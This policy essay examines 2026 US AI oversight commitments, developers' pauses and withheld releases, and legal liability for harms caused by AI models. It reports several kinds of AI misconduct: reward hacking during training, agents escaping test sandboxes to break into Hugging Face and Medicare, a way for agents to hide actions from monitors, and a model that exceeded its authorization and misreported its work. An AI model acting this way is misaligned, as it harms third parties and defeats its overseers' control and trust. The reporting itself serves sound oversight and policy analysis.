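By the first date, the end of December, the companies only have to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for their controls, according to the White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The controls, which are supposed to keep a model from breaking into other people's systems, do not have to be working by then, so each company could choose its own date for them.

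The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could use January to help write the standards, which would be practical, but it would then be assessing the company against rules it had helped draft. The board committee's first review is due by the same day as the standards, so the committee may have little to review beyond whether the company has hired the right people.

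Officials and companies have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The White House statement gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that the companies will coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls. The companies will therefore have a large part in setting the standards for their own audits.

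If the imagined developer were a signatory, it could launch on 13 December, ten days after the meeting, without an auditor, finished standards or a board review, and still meet every deadline.

The meeting also touched on a more immediate danger, AI companies' recent discoveries with implications for the encryption that protects data. According to CNA, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but the public has only the conclusion to go on, and hears it partly from companies that make the models.

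### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

At the Accord's signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. He and Cairncross also run a working group on the Accord.

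Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. The Force is to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others before reporting on AI's risks and opportunities. It also agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". That subject could naturally include who should be able to stop an unsafe model, though the announced topics do not name that question.

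The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have already used stronger language than the Accord does. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the week of their first meeting, they warned companies that they would not tolerate late notice of problems or inadequate efforts to fix them. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

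Such a system would correct a large omission in the Accord, because people outside a company's boardroom could learn that a model is dangerous. It would not by itself make reporting compulsory. The White House did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules in its account of the October meeting, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, and a presidential task force cannot create a legal duty just by announcing an expectation. Its members might have to use their own agencies' powers or ask another department to act. After the Fable episode, companies will probably take the warning seriously, but officials have not published a list of problems to report or a deadline for reporting them.

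## What have developers done on finding a model unsafe?

In 2026, after finding that models were dangerous, Anthropic and OpenAI between them kept two models from the public, slowed a third and paused training three times. No federal law plainly required them to. These decisions were separate from the government's suspension of Fable and its request to delay GPT-5.6.

| Case | What the company found | What it stopped | When the public learned | What ended the halt |
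|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Release to the public | At the time | A safeguarded successor in June |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | A possible "Critical" hacking ability, later confirmed | Parts of its development and release | The day after the finding | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Its agents had broken into another company | Some training, for two weeks or longer | 18 August, after the two weeks | Tighter security and monitoring |
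| Anthropic's pauses, August | Its models had entered real systems during tests | Some tests and higher-risk training | 31 August, after most work had resumed | New monitoring and testing rules |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | An agent in training had reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A few days after it began | Repairs, and training without internet access |
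| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A tendency to exceed its instructions | Release to the public | At the time, through the press | A different model in November |

In each case the company itself decided what to do. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly write "we" in their accounts, so it is hard to know whether a safety team, the chief executive or the board made the final decision.

### When the companies' own rules tell them to stop

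OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage before it is released.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two tests for the Critical level in hacking, either of which is enough. The first is whether a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is whether it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal.

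Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard and judges whether the safeguards meet it. A group of senior staff advises, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule the leaders' decision. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

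In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if a model became too capable for the company's existing safeguards, and to resume only once the safeguards were adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

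Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when competitors are close, because a company with a large lead loses little by waiting. Anthropic's argument is a good reason for a law that binds every developer but a weaker reason for dropping a promise, because every company in a close race could use it and none would stop first. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul, which has no exception for a company with close competitors.

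### Mythos Preview goes to a small group

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February, while Mythos Preview was still in training, that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks that had taught it these habits.

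The finished model, Mythos, posed a different problem because it was very good at hacking. In early April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic gave selected companies access so that they could find flaws in their own software. Apple was one of them, according to MacRumors (2026).

This halt applied only to public release. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public. By November the latest public version was Fable 5.2, which InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) compared with OpenAI's latest models. Anthropic could therefore sell most of what the model could do while keeping the least restricted version for a small group. This is sensible if the safeguards hold, but a company without that option would find it harder to refuse to sell.

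### Astra's 27 days from warning to release

On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. It told a news outlet before publishing the finding the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised to work with government agencies and safety organizations to test the model.

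OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was sure, because a company that waits for proof of a dangerous ability may spend weeks running the model in places it could escape from. But OpenAI never planned to abandon Astra, and within days Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release it.

Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break through the defenses of a well-protected browser and operating system.

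On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. A limited set of organizations got the model first, on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business and Pro customers started getting it a day later, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI meant the limits on Astra's strongest hacking abilities to last longer. Only a small group of trusted testers could use those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

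The Critical rating therefore made OpenAI add safeguards, but it did not by itself keep Astra off the market. Whether that was reasonable depends on how good the safeguards were. OpenAI tested Astra with requests for forbidden hacking help that used tricks to get around its training. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. The real danger should be lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model lets through. Outsiders would most want to know the success rate of attacks on all these layers together, but OpenAI's post does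 not give it.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked to. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of the simulated tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions, and praised it for respecting the limits of its authority.

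### OpenAI pauses training twice

OpenAI's first training pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on work that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

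OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks, often using software tools, and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI wrote that these pauses brought great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fixing only the route the agents had used and carrying on would have cost less.

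The new monitoring also came with something close to an internal duty to halt. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Engineers who want to continue must show that the activity is safe, which is a much better rule than making the safety team prove it is dangerous.

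On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and much of their internal use. This pause was broader than the one in August or any that a rule about releases could have required.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements could have thought that its most capable models were still idle.

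During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still allowed some contact with the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software and decided to train its frontier models without any internet access. The models now train on stored copies of web pages, The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports.

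Outsiders have checked only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

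### The Astra upgrade that OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for public release in October, but news broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

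OpenAI faced a problem very close to the imagined developer's with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it cancelled the launch. The decision is more impressive because the cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework would not obviously have required it. Those thresholds measure a model's capabilities, whereas OpenAI was worried about how this model tended to behave. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its limits, so good behavior in one version evidently does not guarantee it in the next.

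It is unclear how far the halt extended beyond release. OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models three days after news of the shelving, but it has not clearly said in public whether GPT-6.1 Astra was among them.

On 17 November, 50 days after the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for users' hardest projects. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also at the Critical level in hacking, and is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. The release of a more capable model might not fully reassure users who worried about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the delay gave OpenAI seven weeks to work on the fault.

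### Anthropic's pauses come out later

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking hacking tests in an outside evaluator's environment, and a misconfiguration let them reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests. In all these cases, the models were running without their safeguards against hacking for testing purposes.

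Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking evaluations. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some training tasks were still waiting for human review, and others for a better classifier. It is unclear whether all these tasks have since restarted.

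Pausing outside testing made sense here because the tests themselves had become dangerous. Before restarting them, Anthropic asked its partners to check that each test environment was sealed, tell the model plainly what was off limits, and watch it in real time. But outside testers may find dangers that the developer has missed, so a company that paused their tests and kept training could end up knowing less about its model as the model became more capable.

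Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough. By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, so it was probably holding that training back at about the time it said it did not need to slow down. Perhaps it meant that the company as a whole did not need to. When Anthropic disclosed the pauses, Nolan (2026) described it as the second leading lab to reveal a pause.

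Anthropic disclosed two older measures in the same post. In February, it discarded three days of training, which it had not previously publicized, as far as is known. In April, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month after faulty tasks started arriving faster than staff could fix them. During the freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for problems. The public might never have heard about either measure if the July incidents had not pushed Anthropic to explain itself.

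Anthropic did not cite its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for any of this. It made the August pauses even though it had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier. The old pledge might have required more, since Anthropic kept developing its models while it paused the riskiest parts.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

The Hugging Face break-in shows how easily a company can fail to stop testing when it should. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they found ways out and shared them with each other. By 4 July, their activity had caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, according to OpenAI, staff opened a security incident, removed some exposed passwords and keys, and fixed part of the problem before the tests resumed.

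From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen signs of a model getting out of control at least six days earlier, but had treated them as an ordinary security fault. A duty to halt that applied only once a company *concluded* that its model was unsafe would not have required OpenAI to halt on 5 July, because it had not reached that conclusion.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the breach also reached four other services, which were not named. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model (Fortune, 2026). This was the most complete halt of the year, but OpenAI has not publicly named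 the model, so outsiders can hardly check whether a later model is based on it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents it reported on 30 July. If OpenAI had quietly compensated Hugging Face and kept its role secret, Anthropic might have gone on running tests with the same kind of weakness. This is a strong argument for making companies report incidents even when they have already stopped the model involved.

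The second case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned in August of unauthorized access linked to its AI agents, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The delay was between ten days and nearly six weeks.

Some of the delay may have been reasonable. OpenAI was reviewing a great deal of agent activity after July, and it takes time to separate a real intrusion from a harmless visit to a website. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity. Still, OpenAI could have sent a short warning before it finished investigating. The Australian government might not have known to look for anything until it heard from OpenAI, and OpenAI stopping an agent would not have shown officials what that agent had already reached.

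### Would they stop for longer?

The halts of 2026 are good evidence that developers will sometimes stop even when the law doesn't require it. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed products and gave up expensive computing time while competing with each other and preparing to go public. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning in the documentation and would probably have made money from it.

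But the pauses and delays were mostly short. The September pause lasted 11 days, Astra reached its first customers 27 days after OpenAI's public warning, and the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra came within two months. In most of these cases, the company knew fairly well what to fix. Nobody has yet seen what either company would do if it found a danger it did not know how to fix while a competitor was selling an equally capable model, though version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy suggests that Anthropic might not stop.

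The companies also held back releases more readily than they stopped training. They kept Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, and restricted some internal work on the original Astra, on the basis of test results alone. The three broader pauses in training came only after models had reached systems they were not supposed to reach. If the most dangerous behavior appears during training, someone outside the company may already have been harmed before the company pauses.

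A company willing to stop an unsafe model can still release one that it thinks is safe because its tests missed the danger. After investigating its July incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for this behavior, but still finds it difficult to identify the most worrying behavior reliably before release.

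Outsiders cannot calculate how often developers stop when they should, because companies choose what to publish. Some halts never become public, which makes companies look less careful than they are. A company may also find a danger, decide that it is tolerable and tell nobody, which has the opposite effect.

Anthropic does not think that decisions by individual companies are enough. In its August post, it distinguished between a company that puts safety ahead of speed and an industry-wide arrangement that outsiders can verify, and called for the industry-wide arrangement "as soon as possible". No single developer can create such an arrangement by pausing its own work.

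## Can a developer be punished afterwards?

A developer that releases a model it knows to be dangerous may later face legal action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, injured people, its own shareholders or, in theory, a prosecutor. Most of them can do little until something has gone wrong. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an American court ordering a developer to pay for a computer break-in by its model.

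Suppose the imagined developer ignores its test results and launches on time. Two months later, an accounting firm asks the model to trace a missing payment. The model leaves the firm's files, breaks into a hospital's network to look for the record, and crashes the system that schedules operations. One patient has her surgery two days late and suffers a permanent injury.

### When a safety promise becomes a deceptive claim

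Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company deceives consumers if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A safety promise can meet this test even if no statute required it. If a developer claims on its website that its model stays within the limits users set, but its managers have test results showing that it doesn't, the claim is already false when the model launches. The FTC usually presumes that an express claim about a product is material.

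A promise about the company's own conduct, such as never releasing a model above a certain level of risk, is harder to enforce. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it. The company could reply that hardly any customers had read its safety framework. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) still warns the Accord's signatories that regulators and private parties might sue them for unfair or deceptive practices if they break their commitments. Private parties would have to sue under state law, because only the FTC can enforce section 5.

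A company can avoid a deception claim by promising less, or by openly withdrawing a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The hypothetical developer could publish its alarming results and launch the next day without deceiving anyone. In this respect, the law on deception works much like a disclosure duty.

### Unfairness and the possibility of an injunction

A company can act unfairly without saying anything false. Under section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The hospital's patient had never heard of the model, so she could hardly have avoided it. The developer would point to the millions of people who find the model useful, but the FTC could answer that those people would have lost only a few weeks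 of use if the developer had fixed the model first.

This part of section 5 could also apply to internal use, because a company can injure people with a model it has not sold. The FTC has already used section 5 against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes.

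The FTC might not have to wait for the injury. Section 13(b) of the Act lets it ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so in principle it could try to block the developer's launch. It would have to learn of the test results in time and persuade a judge that serious injury was likely, and it does not appear to have tried this against a frontier model. Still, for a purely domestic launch, an injunction would be much more suitable than an export letter.

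The FTC would also have to specify exactly what the company must stop doing. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what that meant. An order not to release "unsafe" models could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have a better chance with an order not to release a specific model until it passes a named test.

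### Why a first violation rarely brings a fine

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, though there are exceptions, such as when the company breaks a specific FTC rule. It can order the company to change its conduct, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court further reduced what a first case can cost a company by ruling that the FTC could not use section 13(b) to get consumers' money back.

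In 2025, the FTC accused a company called Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when a test put its accuracy at 53 percent. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support, but paid no fine.

Facebook is the best-known example of what can happen next. In 2012, the FTC completed a settlement over claims that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook paid nothing and accepted a 20-year order. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for violating that order. A penalty of that size might well make a developer delay releasing an unsafe model, but on the same timetable, a company that broke a safety promise in 2026 would pay nothing until 2033, and then only for its second offense.

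### The FTC inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry also covers METR, one of the two groups that examined OpenAI's internal systems.

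On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests similar to subpoenas. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, were for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The request for marketing materials suggests that officials want to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC would not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).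 No later action is publicly known. At a Senate hearing in early December, the FTC's head of consumer protection, asked about Google, said he could not discuss non-public investigations.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in security tests and the agents hack someone. He told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That explanation would make cases easier to bring because it traces the harm to a company's choice. But it doesn't fit the Hugging Face break-in well, since OpenAI had told its agents to attack test systems and had meant to keep them off the internet.

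How strictly the FTC enforces the law may depend on the White House. Only two of its five seats are filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025. Ferguson also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies.

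### Eight states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. On 14 October, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the suits challenge the design of ChatGPT as well as its advertising. Most of the allegations concern children, medical advice and self-harm. But the states also claim OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing, and one complaint describes its models as "cyberhacking agents", according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

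The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants a judge to restrict the company's advanced AI testing and its development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place. That would be a full halt and would cover internal use. It is also a broad remedy to seek in a consumer protection case. OpenAI would presumably argue that training a model does not deceive consumers in Arkansas.

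Cases against Meta make the threat of penalties easier to take seriously. Methods similar to those in the eight states' suit against OpenAI were used to win $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June for public nuisance and for maintaining a dangerous online product. None of these cases has yet produced a public ruling on whether a developer must hold back a model it knows to be unsafe.

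### What the injured patient would have to prove

The patient could sue the developer for negligence, the ordinary claim for harm caused by carelessness. She would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

Duty may be the easiest of these to prove. People who create a risk of physical injury usually owe reasonable care to anyone they could foresee hurting, including strangers. Causation would be harder, because the developer could blame the accounting firm for giving the model internet access, or the hospital for leaving an old flaw unpatched. A court could divide the blame among them. The developer might also say that nobody could have predicted this particular break-in. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that failing to predict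 every output does not excuse a developer from responsibility for known kinds of failure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*.

The patient's injury clearly counts as damage. If the hospital had caught the model before it crashed anything, and its only loss was the $300,000 it spent on security consultants, it might recover nothing for negligence, because many courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such cases.

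The patient would also have to show that people at the company were careless. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for an employee only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. A model has no legal duties to breach, so the company is not automatically liable for what the model does. The patient would need evidence of what the engineers and managers knew and decided, which the test report provides.

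### How a test result changes the case

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for deciding whether someone had been careless. Under this formula, a precaution is reasonable if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

Suppose waiting a month to fix the model would cost the developer $50 million, and a serious break-in during that month would cause $4 billion of harm. Before the tests, the managers might reasonably put the chance of such a break-in at 0.1 percent. The expected loss would then be $4 million, much less than the cost of waiting. If the tests raise the estimate to 2 percent, the expected loss becomes $80 million, and launching the same model on time is careless because the managers now know more about its risk.

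Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody can measure these probabilities well. But jurors understand a memo warning that the product is dangerous. In the most famous example, Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in fairly slow rear collisions. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981. Punitive damages usually require something worse than carelessness, such as consciously ignoring a danger. A developer that tests its model, reads the alarming results and launches anyway would risk them.

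### Is a model a product?

The patient might do better under product liability, which covers defective design and failure to warn, and sometimes doesn't require proof of carelessness. But these rules generally apply to products, and a model that answers questions over the internet looks partly like a service. Anthropic acknowledged in its stock market filing that the question is unsettled and could affect how much it has to pay, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

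In an early ruling on this question in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

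This ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Conway made it before anyone had proved the facts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. But her distinction would help the hospital's patient more than it helped Garcia. The patient is complaining that the model broke into a computer, not about anything it said, and a break-in sounds much more like a defect.

### Could the Accord define reasonable care?

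A company that did not sign the Accord might still lose a lawsuit because of it. Arnold & Porter says people may come to see voluntary standards as the industry norm, and courts could then use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Courts could more easily use the Accord this way because its controls are meant for every frontier developer. A patient's lawyer could ask why the imagined developer had no external auditor when six of its competitors had promised to hire one.

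*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further, arguing that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force because American courts look at what is reasonable, not merely at what is common. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

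The argument is good but has limits. A jury can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable care but doesn't have to follow it. The Accord's audits have barely begun, so in 2026 a lawyer could cite only the promise of audits. A signatory with an auditor and a diligent board committee could cite both in its defense, even if the committee had read the test results and approved the launch.

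The Accord helps a plaintiff who argues that the company should have had an auditor, but she must also show that an auditor would have prevented her injury. It is less useful to a plaintiff who argues that the company should have waited, because no part of it expressly requires waiting. The promise to stop in the Seoul commitments is better evidence for that argument.

### What shareholders are entitled to know

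Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and lawyers have been working on one for OpenAI, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Once a developer is listed, its shareholders can also sue over a fall in the share price, even if the model never hurts anyone.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares issued under a registration statement can sue if the document contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company intended to deceive them. For other statements, investors mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires proof of intent or serious recklessness and applies to private companies too. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate that rule, though a misleading half-truth can.

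Google provides a close precedent. In 2018, it found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. It fixed the flaw but told nobody for months, after staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Meanwhile, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court revived the shareholders' lawsuit in 2021, reasoning that warning investors that something could happen may mislead them if it has already happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

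The imagined developer would make the same mistake if it told investors that its models "may" exceed their limits when its tests showed that its latest model had. The test result would have to be material, but one revealing a fault that could delay a flagship model probably would be.

Anthropic seems to have taken this risk seriously. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", describes cases in which four models broke out of their test environments, and discloses that it put off pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the filing plays down the danger. A shareholder would find it hard to claim that Anthropic never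 mentioned the danger, though a general warning would not necessarily excuse hiding a specific test result.

Investor law may therefore lead to the disclosure of findings that the June order and the Accord would leave private. But it protects people who buy shares, so a danger to hospitals might not be material if it didn't threaten the company's profits, and the patient would get none of the money if the shareholders won.

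### Why a model's break-in may not be a crime

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. In 1986, Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in part of the statute so that it would not apply to people who gained unauthorized access by mistake.

In the hospital case, it is hard to find anyone with that intent. The accountant wanted to trace a payment, and the developer's managers wanted to launch on time. The managers knew that the model might break into a computer somewhere, but knowingly taking a risk is normally recklessness rather than intent. The Act has a separate offense for recklessly damaging a computer, but it applies only if the access was intentional. A prosecutor's best case would be against managers who had watched the model break into the same company every night and kept giving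 it the same task.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. He fears that an agent might commit an act for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His claim is slightly too broad if it includes negligence, but the worry is fair for hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for some losses, but they, like prosecutors, must show that someone violated the Act, and it expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

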